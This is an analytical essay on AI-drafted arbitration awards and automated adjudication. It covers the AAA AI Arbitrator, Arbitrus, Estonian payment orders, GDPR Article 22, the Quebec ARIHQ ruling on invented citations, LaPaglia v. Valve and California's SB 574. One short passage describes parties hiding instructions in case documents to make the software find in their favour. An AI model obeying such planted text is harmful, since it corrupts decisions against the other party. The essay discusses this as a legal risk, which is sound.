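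Supporters of this arrangement can point out that judges have long signed opinions that their law clerks drafted, and few people think the clerk decided the case. The argument also has some force in small disputes, where the realistic alternative to an AI-drafted award may be no award. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* presents the tool as a supervised workflow for a narrow set of disputes in which users have repeatedly asked for lower costs.

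A human signature can help an award withstand a legal challenge. Under the New York Convention, the treaty by which courts enforce foreign awards, an award has to be "made by arbitrators". Akin Gump expects the human role to reduce the risk of a challenge on this ground, though perhaps not to remove it. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, doubts that American courts would have to enforce an award that no human had signed off on, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026). A Californian bill, SB 574, would bar arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative AI, so it would matter whether the arbitrator or the AI actually made the decision.

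Bovens and Kun describe accountability as requiring someone who has to explain a decision and may face consequences for it. Under the AI-led rules, the parties get brief reasons, which is more than a fast-track arbitrator owes them. But they also agree that they cannot hold the arbitrator or the AAA liable, or call either to testify in a court case about the arbitration. The homeowner therefore cannot have the arbitrator questioned under oath about whether they opened her photographs or changed any of the draft.

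Arbitrators normally have this kind of immunity, and it is less troubling when the arbitrator has done the reasoning. With an AI draft, the person who signs can correct one award but cannot repair the software. The AAA can repair it, but the same rule protects the AAA too. If the tool regularly undervalued defective tiling, 20 arbitrators might each take responsibility for a bad award by signing it, but none of them could fix the tool to prevent the next one.

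### The arbitrator reads the summary first

Critics also doubt that the person who signs has really decided. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, worries that arbitrators will become reviewers of machine output, with their work shifting from original reasoning to "post-hoc validation". Part of the concern is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. Researchers have tested how well reviewers resist this bias, but the critics' concern would matter even if arbitrators were attentive.

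By the time the arbitrator considers the tile dispute, the software has selected the key issues and the facts that go into the summary. Suppose it lists the main issue as whether the homeowner had a right to withhold the whole $8,000. The homeowner probably did not, so the arbitrator could answer correctly and approve a draft that awards the builder everything, and a reviewer would find no false statement in it. The same arbitrator might have taken off $3,000 if the main issue had been how much the work was worth with the tiles coming loose.

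The AAA's workflow is less like a judge working with a law clerk than it looks. A judge usually tells the clerk which way the case should come out, then reads the draft to check whether the reasoning is sound, whereas the AAA's software proposes the outcome.

The AAA's staged procedure addresses part of this criticism. An arbitrator who edits the issues before seeing the analysis has a real chance to change the question, and Dechert describes the arbitrator as directing the software to produce the analysis and the draft. This is considerably better than asking an arbitrator to sign a finished award. The procedure would be better still if arbitrators had to read the parties' own submissions and record a provisional view before opening any AI-written text except the summaries the parties had corrected.

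According to Mondaq's *The AAA-ICDR's AI Arbitrator*, the safeguard of human review depends on how closely arbitrators study the underlying case, and it is uncertain how they can do so while still saving time. A hypothetical example suggests that they can save some time. Suppose an arbitrator spends four hours reading a file and four hours writing the award. If AI reduces the writing to one hour and the arbitrator still reads everything, the total falls from eight hours to five, a saving of 37.5 percent. If the arbitrator reads only the summary, for half an hour, the total falls to an hour and a half, a saving of 81 percent. Reading the whole file still allows a worthwhile saving, but reading only the summary saves more than twice as much time, and the parties cannot tell which the arbitrator did.

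The American Arbitration Association's *The AI Arbitrator*, a supporter's essay from May 2026, responds to the charge of rubber-stamping by trusting arbitrators to recognise that they are part of an important experiment and to be "extra vigilant". The first few arbitrators probably will be, but that is weak evidence of how carefully someone will read the two-hundredth draft after 199 that needed only light edits.

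Publishing figures on human review would be better than asking parties to trust it. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties would want to know whether the review confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. The AAA could report, without naming anyone, how often arbitrators change the winner or the amount in the AI's draft. A low rate would be ambiguous, since it could result from good drafts or lazy reviewers. A rate that stayed high would at least show that arbitrators were using their power to disagree. If the rate fell steadily while the software stayed the same, that would be a warning that arbitrators might be reviewing drafts less carefully.

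### JAMS and undisclosed AI use

JAMS, a large American competitor of the AAA, has kept AI further from the decision. According to Bloomberg Government, as of February 2026 JAMS had issued guidelines for cases about AI systems and offered AI transcription, which produces a draft record of a hearing in real time, but it had no tool for drafting awards. A transcription error can change the meaning of testimony, but people who were at the hearing can correct it, and the transcript contains no proposed outcome. Arbitrators at JAMS still have to work from the parties' words and develop the reasoning without an AI draft, at the usual cost.

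That comparison assumes the arbitrator does not privately paste the file into a chatbot. Because arbitration is confidential, nobody knows how many arbitrators do this. The AAA tells arbitrators to exercise independent judgement, verify AI output against trusted sources and disclose the tools they use, but an arbitrator who ignores this guidance may never be found out. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* notes that excessive reliance on AI is hard to detect without obvious signs such as invented citations. With the AI Arbitrator, both parties at least know that software wrote the first draft and have had a chance to correct its account of their case.

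## AI decides first and a human hears the appeal

An arbitrator who has 200 draft decisions to check and reads only the summaries before signing adds some delay but little judgement. Some supporters of automation would therefore remove the requirement for an arbitrator to sign. The software's decision would bind the parties unless the loser asked for a person to decide the case afresh.

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who gave several speeches on AI while he was head of civil justice in England and Wales, sees a weakness in having judges sign off on AI decisions. He argued in his *John Lehane Memorial Lecture* (2026) that a judge with 1,000 decisions to approve will approve whatever the machine recommends, because of pressure of time and money.

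A court could save time by having its judges hear appeals instead of checking every AI draft. Suppose it receives 10,000 small disputes a year, and a judge needs two hours to decide one from scratch or half an hour to check an AI draft properly. Checking every draft takes 5,000 hours. If the AI decides first and 15 percent of cases are appealed, the judges spend 3,000 hours, and each person who appeals gets two hours of a judge's attention instead of half an hour. Appeals take less time overall as long as fewer than a quarter of cases are appealed.

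No human looks at the other 8,500 cases. That is fine if the losing parties accept the result, but not if they had a good case and gave up. A court cannot tell from the appeal rate alone which of these happened.

### Disputes that nobody would otherwise decide

For many small claims, the realistic alternative to a decision by AI is no decision. A builder who would probably sue over an unpaid $8,000 invoice may well write off one for $300, because a day at the courthouse costs him more than that in lost work.

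Richard Susskind, a British writer on law and technology, made this argument for online courts generally in *Online Courts and the Future of Justice* (2019). He holds that a court is a service and need not be a place, that more people in the world have internet access than access to justice, and that reformers should compare a new system with existing courts rather than ideal ones. He also suggested that people stuck in a long backlog might accept a reliable prediction of the court's decision as the decision itself. Such a prediction would repeat the judges' usual mistakes, but someone facing a wait of several years could still be better off accepting it.

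Vos (2026) writes in *Justice for all, justice for the accused* that England and Wales have about 15 million disputes a year. He expects more, since anyone can now use a chatbot to turn a pile of documents into an arguable claim for free. He thinks most people will accept a rougher answer in a dispute about £50 than in one about millions. In an earlier speech (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025), he suggested that injury claimants might rather have an AI set their damages now than wait two years for a judge to reach a similar figure, especially if they could still appeal to the judge.

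Some people may also trust software more than a person. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues point out in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) that an AI could help when the two sides of a business dispute cannot find an impartial person they both accept. They add that AI systems are also biased, and less neutral than many people expect.

### Volokh's opinion-writing contest

A court would need a way to tell when the software is good enough, and *Chief Justice Robots* (Volokh, 2019) proposes judging it by its written opinions. Eugene Volokh, then a law professor at UCLA, imagines that programs first learn to write briefs well enough to beat human lawyers in competitions. The same technology could then write judicial opinions, which a panel of humans would score against those of human judges. If the software won regularly and engineers could protect it against hacking, Volokh thinks people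 should in principle accept it as a judge. Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) summarises the pass mark as opinions on a par with a human judge's or better.

Volokh does not think it matters whether the program understands anything. People cannot inspect a human judge's reasoning directly either, so they rely on the written opinion, and hard cases have no established correct answer to check it against.

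This is a good reply to those who would reject a sound decision only because a machine wrote it. The test is a weaker guide to who should win, because a good enough writer can be persuasive on either side. If a program could write a winning opinion for either the builder or the homeowner, its victory would not show that it had picked the right party. The problem is worse in small claims, which mostly depend on facts. A panel that reads only the opinion about the loose tiles cannot tell if the program misread the photographs. It would need the whole file and, ideally, several judges' independent decisions on the same file for comparison.

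The condition about hacking covers instructions hidden in documents as well as break-ins. A party could hide text telling the software to find in that party's favour, and a language model might follow it even though a human judge would ignore it.

### Consent, or a small enough sum

Supporters collectively want four protections: consent or low stakes, notice that software will decide, written reasons, and an easy route to a person. In the tile dispute, the homeowner would learn at the start that software will decide. She would have agreed to this, or the sum would be small enough for legislators to make it compulsory. She would get written reasons, including how the software assessed her photographs. If she lost, she could take the case to a judge by ticking a box, without first identifying a legal error, and she would not have to pay in the meantime.

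In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* (2026), Vos says machines will inevitably inform or direct routine judicial decisions. But he would let people give up a human decision only with "fully informed consent", and only after careful debate and legislation. He argues that a government may use AI to set someone's pension, but a court is that person's last chance to challenge the amount.

Vos's legal reason is Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a hearing by an "independent and impartial tribunal". He thinks an AI can probably never be one, though he acknowledges that others disagree. In February 2026 he told an audience at the Old Bailey that it is always possible to have machines decide first and human judges hear appeals, but that this "raises problems about where the lines are to be drawn". Six months later he still treated it as an open question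 whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human.

Consent is the most protective of these conditions, but it is also the most likely to defeat the purpose, because a debtor gains from delay and has little reason to agree to a decision in minutes. Vos expects agreement to become automatic once people see how much quicker and cheaper the machine is. The slow start of the AAA's AI Arbitrator, which also needs both sides to agree, suggests otherwise. Vos also cites eBay's 60 million disputes a year as machine decisions that people happily accept, but many of those disputes ended in negotiation.

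A country that wants AI to clear its backlog would probably have to make a first decision by AI compulsory in disputes over small sums. Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights may allow this. The European Court of Human Rights has long let officials who are not independent tribunals decide first, for example on administrative penalties, if the person can then go to a court with full power to reconsider the facts and the law. It has been stricter where the first decision comes from a court. Legislators might therefore do better to call the AI's decision an administrative assessment rather than a judgment, provided that the appeal is a fresh review.

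### A private provider with an AI judge

Arbitrus, from the American start-up Fortuna Arbitration, is the most openly ambitious private service. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), two of whom founded the company, present it as end-to-end AI arbitration in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It*. They expect private automated arbitration to take over large parts of what public courts now do, and call this outcome the "Arbitration State".

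LawSites' *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service* (2025) describes a service in which a group of statistical models votes on the basic outcome. A large language model then supplies the legal reasoning, and another program checks the result. The parties can submit video, including video cross-examination of witnesses, and the company promises a decision within three days of the final hearing.

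In this design, one model decides the outcome and a different model then writes the reasons. Those reasons may be sound, but they are not necessarily why the builder won. A homeowner who reads them to decide whether to appeal could be answering an argument that had no influence on the result.

The company behind Arbitrus also planned to have people review the outputs, at least at first. At launch, the system was therefore closer to AI drafting than its publicity suggests.

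The founders say it cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000, but the published fees for commercial cases are not flat:

| Commercial claim | Filing fee | Closing fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $75,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 | $5,000 |
| $75,000–150,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $10,000 |
| $150,000–500,000 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| $2 million | $10,000 | $20,000 (1 percent) | $30,000 |

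The saving on small claims is also much less than 90 percent. Gandall and colleagues estimate that an efficient human arbitrator charging $500 an hour would spend 21 hours on a case worth less than $75,000, which comes to $10,500. Arbitrus would charge about half that. The AAA's tool costs $2,500, including a human arbitrator. Arbitrus charges consumers less, starting at $225.

The founders tested the system on 100 hypothetical disputes and found no invented sources, no incomplete answers and two sources that did not support the point they were cited for. These results concern the quality of the written opinions and do not show that the right side won.

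### The Estonian "robot judge"

The story of an Estonian robot judge comes from a *Wired* article of March 2019, and the World Economic Forum's *Estonia is building a 'robot judge' to help clear a legal backlog* (2019) repeated it the same month. In this version, the justice ministry had asked the government's chief data officer, Ott Velsberg, to design a system that would decide small claims, and a human judge could revise its decisions.

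The Estonian Ministry of Justice's *Estonia does not develop AI Judge* (2022) calls the *Wired* article misleading and states that the Estonian public sector never had a project to develop an AI judge "or even an ambition" for one. The ministry did plan to automate payment orders, a simple procedure for undisputed debts that handled about half of the country's civil cases.

Software issues binding orders in that procedure. Since 2014, Estonian law has allowed the court's information system to issue them without a signature if it can automatically verify that the case meets the requirements, according to Riigi Teataja's *Code of Civil Procedure*. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Estonia* (2026) describes the procedure, which covers claims of up to €8,000, as semi-automated. People still check matters such as whether the court has jurisdiction and whether the debtor received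 the documents.

If the tile dispute arose in Estonia, the builder would apply online and the court would send the homeowner a proposal for payment. If she objected, the case could go to ordinary proceedings. If she neither paid nor objected in time, the system could issue the order, and the builder could enforce it at once, even before she received it.

The order resembles a default judgment, which a claimant wins because the other side did not respond. The software does not weigh two sides, because it never has to decide why the tiles came loose. The example shows that a state can let software issue binding orders, but it is very little evidence that software can judge a contested case.

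The procedure also lacks some of the protections that supporters of AI-first decisions want. The debtor has only 15 days to appeal after receiving the order, or 30 if she receives it abroad. She needs a specific ground, such as late delivery of the proposal, a good reason for not responding or a claim that is evidently unjustified. Parties learn that they are in a fast-track procedure, but the official description does not expressly state that the first decision is semi-automated.

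ERR News' *Estonian courts stop processing expedited payment orders in payday loan cases* reports that judges concluded the fast-track procedure did not suit consumer credit, and the courts stopped using it for payday loans. The volume of claims had revealed that lenders were not following the rules on responsible lending. Lenders in an ordinary case have to submit evidence for a judge to assess, but under the fast-track procedure a borrower with a good defence could have lost by not responding.

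Latvia has considered going further, with payment orders made by no judge "or any other person". Rieksta-Liepiņa (2025), a lawyer at its justice ministry, described the plan to Estonian officials in *EOPP and the Estonian Code of Civil Procedure* and asked whether Estonia's system had ever generated an erroneous order. In 2020, Estonia's chief justice, Villu Kõve, suggested that AI might handle standard matters from beginning to end, with humans involved only in disputes or appeals. He limited this to matters that leave no room for discretion, which would exclude the tile dispute.

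### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The closest existing rule on such decisions is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A judgment for $8,000 clearly has legal effects. The article protects only individuals, so the homeowner could rely on it but an incorporated builder could not.

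Article 22 allows fully automated decisions in three cases, although Vos describes it as seemingly preventing them. The decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records.

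An arbitration provider would probably rely on consent, and a court on legislation. The human intervention required by Article 22 of the GDPR is much weaker than a fresh review. It does not guarantee a hearing or an independent reviewer, so a company could assign one of its own employees. Courts have to comply with the GDPR, but data protection authorities cannot supervise them when they act as courts.

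An organisation cannot always avoid the EU's rule on automated decisions by having a person make the final decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's protection, because the lender does not know how SCHUFA calculated the score and the rule would not apply to SCHUFA.

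The same reasoning could apply to AI-drafted awards. If arbitrators almost always sign what the software proposes, a party could argue that the draft was the real decision. The SCHUFA case was about credit, and a court might treat arbitrators differently because they have a duty to decide independently. But under the ruling, how arbitrators handle drafts in practice matters more than the label "human in the loop".

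Lawmakers have since moved towards allowing more automation. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as a list of permitted cases, and clarifying that a contract can justify an automated decision even where a person could have made it. Britain went further with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced the general bar for most decisions with duties to inform people, hear their objections and let them obtain human intervention. These duties nearly match the conditions set by supporters of AI-first decisions, but they do not include a new hearing.

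### American awards without a human arbitrator

In *The Silicon Arbiter*, Evans (2026) argues that under the Federal Arbitration Act, American courts cannot confirm an award made by AI alone, even if both parties agreed to it.

Evans argues that "arbitrator" in the Act means a person, because the word had that meaning when Congress passed the Act in 1925 and courts cannot update it. He finds further support in the grounds for setting an award aside, which include corruption, partiality and misconduct, because he thinks only a human can commit them. If courts enforced AI awards, nobody could use these grounds to challenge invented facts or systematic bias, a problem Evans calls the "vacatur gap". He adds that the parties' consent does not solve this problem. Two companies could agree to settle a dispute by coin toss or trial by combat, but a court would not treat the result as an arbitration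 award.

The *Hall Street* ruling, which limits what parties can change by contract, supports Evans on this point. His historical argument is weaker because it relies on the principle that a statute's meaning is fixed when Congress enacts it. In *Wisconsin Central v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court stated that principle but added that new applications may arise as the world changes. Even if "arbitrator" has kept its 1925 meaning of someone chosen to decide a dispute, judges would still have to settle whether software now fits it.

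The grounds for review also leave a smaller gap than Evans suggests. A court can set aside an award if a party obtained it by fraud, which should cover hidden instructions to the software, or if the arbitrator exceeded the powers given in the contract. Neither ground covers a program that consistently undervalues defective tiling by mistake, but courts seldom correct a human arbitrator's honest mistakes either.

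Supporters of automated awards can rely on the Federal Arbitration Act, which requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. Amy Schmitz made this point to Bloomberg Government, though she has doubts about unsigned awards. David Horton of UC Davis doubts that a state could ban AI in arbitration outright, because federal law overrides state rules that interfere with arbitration's fundamental features. That could be a problem for California's SB 574, which the state senate passed in January 2026.

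In the first American case to raise the issue, John LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set aside an award in favour of the video game company Valve, alleging that the arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the dispute. According to Law360's *2026 Int'l Arbitration Trends*, he argued that the parties had expected a decision "rendered by a human arbitrator". In December 2025 the court dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction without settling the issue, because the case raised no federal question and the amount was below the $75,000 threshold. Most small AI awards would meet the same obstacle, so state courts may have to decide whether they are enforceable.

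A winner whose award fails under the Act might still sue the loser for breaking a promise to accept the AI's decision. Courts often enforce contracts that let an outside expert set a price or value a loss, and a judge might treat the software similarly. But the builder would then have to bring an ordinary lawsuit over his $8,000 and face the delay and expense he chose arbitration to avoid.

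## The case that only a human may decide

Those who think only a human may decide regard a human judge as part of what a court owes each party. On their view, a court using perfectly accurate software could give the homeowner with the loose tiles the right result and still treat her unjustly. Supporters of AI-first decisions, by contrast, think people can give up a human judge for a faster or cheaper answer.

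### Hearing, discretion and answerability

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in 1978 that adjudication differs from other ways of settling matters because each party participates by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. In his view, anything that "destroys the meaning of that participation" also destroys adjudication. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) infer from this in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* that automated adjudication is a contradiction in terms to the extent that machines cannot respond to reasons.

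A language model can often respond to an argument that nobody programmed into it, which early dispute software could not do. If the homeowner adds that the builder tiled over damp plaster, the model's draft may well change. A court could test this by changing one argument at a time in the same file. Fuller's point is therefore weaker against language models than against fixed rules, unless responding to a reason requires understanding it.

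Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, gives a reason that is harder to address with better software. He thinks law treats people with respect, "as though they had a view or perspective of their own" on how a rule applies to them. A judge who listens to the homeowner could have been in her position, and might be ashamed to ignore a good point. Software can process her view, but it is doubtful that it can respect her. Still, the legal system already does without much of this in small cases, such as when a fast-track arbitrator decides from documents and never meets the homeowner.

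The bathroom contract probably does not state how much to deduct for loose tiles, so someone has to use discretion to decide what is fair between this builder and this homeowner. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. They criticise the common view that machines must be an improvement because human judgment is so flawed. Their point is strongest in a sentencing hearing, where a judge may show mercy, and weaker in an invoice dispute, where discretion can simply mean that two judges deduct different sums from identical bills.

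The law professor Frank Pasquale emphasizes answerability. In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines* (2019), he argues that due process and appeals depend on explanations from persons, for persons, and that a responsible person has to express the reasons. Some accounts of accountability are satisfied if a software company can pay a penalty when its program fails, but that would not be enough for Pasquale, because nobody at the company has weighed the homeowner's case or can tell her why she lost.

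An appeal to a person who decides the case afresh would meet many of these demands, though at a later stage. Defenders of the human-only position therefore need to explain why a human must make the first decision. Their best answer is probably that many people who lose do not appeal, so they never get the human hearing that is supposed to make the system acceptable.

### Huq's case against a right to a human decision

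Many governments have endorsed what they call a right to a human decision. *The right to human decision* lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay. Despite its name, the right in their AI ethics guidelines only requires that a person with final authority can review important AI decisions. A court where AI decides first and a human hears the appeal could satisfy it.

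The law professor Aziz Huq is the best-known critic of a right to a human decision. His *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) discusses state decisions, such as those on welfare and bail, and observes that European law has embraced the right and American law is moving toward it. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, he examines the possible justifications for the right and finds each inadequate. He would rather give people a right to better decisions, from humans or machines, and tentatively suggests that a right to a well-calibrated machine decision has a stronger basis.

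According to the critique, a court can provide the benefits people expect of a human judge without having a human decide the case. It can let the homeowner present evidence, require reasons for the decision and, if she wants a lower risk of error, measure errors. A human judge does not guarantee these benefits, since people who decide disputes sometimes issue awards without reasons.

This is a strong reply to people who want a human judge for the sake of accuracy or explanation. It does not refute Waldron or Pasquale, who could say that a person may be entitled to a human listener even when the listener decides no better. But it does force them to put a price on that entitlement. Suppose judges decide 90 of every 100 small claims correctly and software decides 95. A human-only rule then produces five more wrong decisions per 100 cases, and the people who lose those cases may not feel respected.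 (The figures are invented, and the argument looks very different if they are the other way round.)

### ARIHQ v. Santé Québec

On 22 April 2026, a Canadian court set aside an arbitration award drafted by AI. The court had to decide what parties lose when an arbitrator hands the reasoning to AI. The ruling appears to be the first of its kind by a state court, according to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*.

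Centre de Santé Osman, which provides residential care for adults in Montreal, claimed about CA$1,225,000 from the public health authority that is now part of Santé Québec. The claim covered August 2019 to July 2022, when the centre had beds officially available but had not yet received its first resident. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Under the national agreement that governed their contracts, the centre or its association, ARIHQ, had 90 days to file a notice of disagreement. ARIHQ filed one in August 2024, about two and a half years late.

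The parties had to choose an arbitrator from a list of ten. The one they chose heard the case for half a day in July 2025 and dismissed the claim a month later. ARIHQ and the care home had argued that Quebec law gives people three years to sue over a breach of contract and forbids them to agree on a different period. The arbitrator answered that the 90-day notice was a valid contractual deadline and cited five authorities.

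He had cited an academic article, three court judgments and an arbitration award, none of which existed. The reference numbers for the judgments led to unrelated cases, and Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the award did not exist. A real decision with a similar number concerned a 30-day limit in a statute, whereas his citation was for a limit in a contract.

The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) explains that a legal mistake would not have been enough to overturn the award, because Quebec courts, like American ones, do not review awards on the merits. The court also rejected the argument that the deadline violated public policy, because Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a 120-day notice requirement in a construction contract. The arbitrator could therefore have cited that real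 case to support his conclusion.

#### Why the court called it delegation

Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure allows a court to set an award aside when the arbitrator has not followed the applicable procedure, though it does not list the use of AI as a ground. Justice Martin Sheehan held that this procedure includes a decision by the arbitrator the parties chose, because parties choose arbitrators for their expertise, experience and integrity. He cited the maxim "he who decides must hear".

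He also treated writing the reasons as part of deciding. Quebec's Court of Appeal had observed that judges often discover a first impression is wrong only when they try to give reasons for it. This is a better argument against AI drafting than the invented cases, because it applies even when every citation is correct. An arbitrator who edits a fluent AI draft may never find out whether their own reasons would have been coherent.

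Another argument was based on the secrecy rule that an arbitrator may not discuss a case with outsiders after the hearing, so that the award reflects only the arbitrator's opinion.

The judge drew support from the Canadian Judicial Council's September 2024 guidelines on AI in the courts, under which judges may not delegate their decision-making authority to an assistant or a computer program, however capable. He read this as a clear ban on delegating the drafting of a judgment to AI. But the sentence he quoted only bars judges from delegating the decision, and whether drafting counts as deciding is the point in dispute. The guidelines were also written for judges, and he extended the principle to an arbitrator.

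Santé Québec objected that nobody had produced expert evidence of AI use. The court answered that a civil case requires proof only on the balance of probabilities. In his own analysis, the arbitrator had relied only on the five false references. The other cases in the award appeared in summaries of the parties' arguments. The court concluded that he had delegated his authority and abdicated his role of reviewing the result.

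The references are better evidence that the arbitrator failed to check them than that he delegated the decision. He might have decided after the hearing that the claim was too late and then asked a chatbot for supporting cases. But his published reasons rested entirely on law that did not exist, and it is hard to see how the parties could have established which part of the thinking was his.

The court still had to decide whether the breach was serious and how far it had affected the award. It found that the invented authorities were "central to the arbitrator's reasoning", and that a party could reasonably believe a proper check would have made him reconsider. This is the least convincing step, because the court had just cited a real precedent that pointed the same way as the invented ones. According to Wolters Kluwer, some courts that apply the New York Convention require proof that the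 outcome would have been different without the breach. This award might have survived that test.

#### What arbitrators may still do

Under the ruling, arbitrators may still use research assistants, clerks, translators, help with citations, and notes prepared by the lawyers, and they may consult colleagues. According to a commentary by Gowling WLG, they may not let someone or something else take over the reasoning and writing.

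Santé Québec cited Canadian immigration decisions that courts had upheld even though officers used a program called Chinook. The judge found that these cases did not help Santé Québec, because Chinook is an Excel-based tool that displays an applicant's information more conveniently, and the evidence in those cases showed that an officer had made the decision.

The Quebec Superior Court also declined to condemn every award with false references or AI drafting. An award could stand if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a minor issue. On an ordinary appeal, a judge might uphold a correct decision despite a faulty procedure. In arbitration, however, a court that cannot review the merits cannot uphold a sound result by supplying proper reasons, so it must either enforce the award or make the parties start again.

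The court ordered the parties to select a new arbitrator within 60 days, so the dispute, which began in 2021, went back to the stage it had reached in 2024. The care home did not win any money, and Santé Québec can still argue that the claim came too late.

The reasoning may matter outside Quebec, because the rule on arbitration procedure closely resembles those in the New York Convention and the UNCITRAL Model Law, which many countries have used as a template for their arbitration statutes. It is less clear how the reasoning would apply to the AI Arbitrator, whose users agree in advance that software will write the draft. They would have little basis to complain that they expected the arbitrator to write alone, but they could complain if the arbitrator signed without reviewing anything.

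### LaPaglia v. Valve

John LaPaglia's challenge to the award in favour of Valve rested on much weaker evidence. He had bought computer games on the company's Steam platform and claimed that anticompetitive conduct had cost him $3,266.72. The arbitrator combined his case with those of 22 other people, held a two-week hearing and ruled for Valve on 7 January 2025.

LaPaglia's petition to set the award aside pointed to statements in the award that nobody had made in the hearing or in the documents. One concerned a partnership between Sony and Microsoft. Another said that the gaming platform Roblox had done well with horror elements. The petition called this untrue, though Roblox does host popular horror games. According to Reynolds, in *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, LaPaglia also alleged that the arbitrator had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing and wanting to finish before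 a trip. The award came 15 days after the final briefs, over the Christmas holidays.

A law clerk for LaPaglia's lawyer had then asked ChatGPT whether a person or AI had written the Roblox paragraph, and it answered that the style suggested AI. *Iffy Claim*, a post on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces Valve's reply that this was LaPaglia's only evidence. Valve added that an arbitrator had recently sanctioned his lawyer in the arbitration for a brief with AI-fabricated citations, and that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 judgment that does not contain it. The blog traced the quotation to an old annotation on the case.

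In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of California did not decide the question of AI because it lacked jurisdiction. LaPaglia's original claims rested partly on federal competition law, but under a 2022 Supreme Court decision, a federal judge must find jurisdiction in the request to set the award aside, not in the underlying dispute. For the same reason, the court could not count the sums at stake in the arbitration, and the award itself was for zero dollars.

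Someone with better evidence could try the state courts, or a federal court that had paused a lawsuit while the arbitration went ahead. NCLC, a consumer law organisation, distinguishes this second situation from the usual one. According to Valve, a Washington state court had already confirmed this award in June 2025.

The two cases differ most in what the challengers could prove. In Quebec, anyone with a legal database could confirm that the judgments did not exist. LaPaglia had only odd sentences, which people also write, and a chatbot's opinion.

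### California's SB 574

California's governor signed SB 574 on 30 September 2026, after the state assembly passed it by 75 votes to none. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces, adds section 1282.1 to the Code of Civil Procedure. Under this section, an arbitrator "shall not delegate any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. An arbitrator also may not rely on AI-generated information from outside the record without first telling the parties and, as far as practical, letting them comment.

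The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for Californian laws passed in 2026, because it has no urgency clause and sets no date of its own. It does not specify whether it covers arbitrations already under way.

Descriptions of SB 574 often include duties that legislators removed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574 (Umberg)* (2026), the June draft would have barred arbitrators from giving AI any task that could influence a procedural or substantive decision. It would also have barred them from replacing their own analysis with AI, or from assuming that a source exists when the tool cannot give a checkable citation. A further clause made arbitrators responsible for every aspect of the award. Legislators deleted that clause, as the successive versions in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) show, but GovBuddy's summary still lists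 it.

It is unclear how much the deletions changed. The committee thought the specific bans mostly restated the ban on delegation. If so, the shorter version could forbid nearly as much as the longer one. The American Arbitration Association, which had opposed the bill unless amended, could argue instead that legislators removed the ban on influential tasks because they meant to allow some of those tasks.

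#### Does an AI-drafted award comply?

The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, predicted that the bill would make the AI Arbitrator "virtually unusable" in California, and the law firm Reed Smith thought it could not be used at all in cases arbitrated there. Both were commenting on earlier drafts, but those drafts already contained the ban on delegating any part of the process, which is now law.

In the tile dispute, the answer probably depends on the task:

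| What the AI does | Likely position under section 1282.1 |
|---|---|
| Finds a photograph or a date in the file | Allowed |
| Summarises both sides' submissions | Probably allowed if the arbitrator also reads them |
| Improves the wording of reasons the arbitrator wrote | Probably allowed |
| Lists the issues the arbitrator has to decide | Doubtful, because the choice of question can determine the winner |
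| Proposes the outcome and writes the reasons | Doubtful, and probably barred if the arbitrator only skims them |
| States from general knowledge how long tiles last | Allowed only with disclosure beforehand and, as far as practical, a chance to comment |

A supporter of AI drafting would say that an arbitrator who can edit or reject every line has not delegated anything, because delegating means handing something over. SB 574 gives this reading some support. Its rules for lawyers forbid them to delegate the practice of law to AI but let them use AI to assist in it, so legislators evidently distinguished between delegation and assistance. The disclosure rule would also make little sense if arbitrators could not use AI at all.

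An opponent would reply that the ban covers "any part" of the process, and that choosing a provisional winner is a part. The AAA's rules describe the software as making "a preliminary decision", which weakens any argument that it makes none. The opponent has the stronger argument if the software proposes the outcome before the arbitrator has formed a view. If the arbitrator first reads the file, settles the issues and records a provisional outcome, and the AI then writes up that outcome, the award has a good chance of complying.

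Section 1282.1 may apply even if both parties agree to use AI, because it has no exception for consent. It also sets no penalty. A homeowner who wanted to enforce the ban would probably have to ask a court to set the award aside on an existing ground, such as that the arbitrator exceeded their powers. She would also need to find out how the arbitrator reached the decision.

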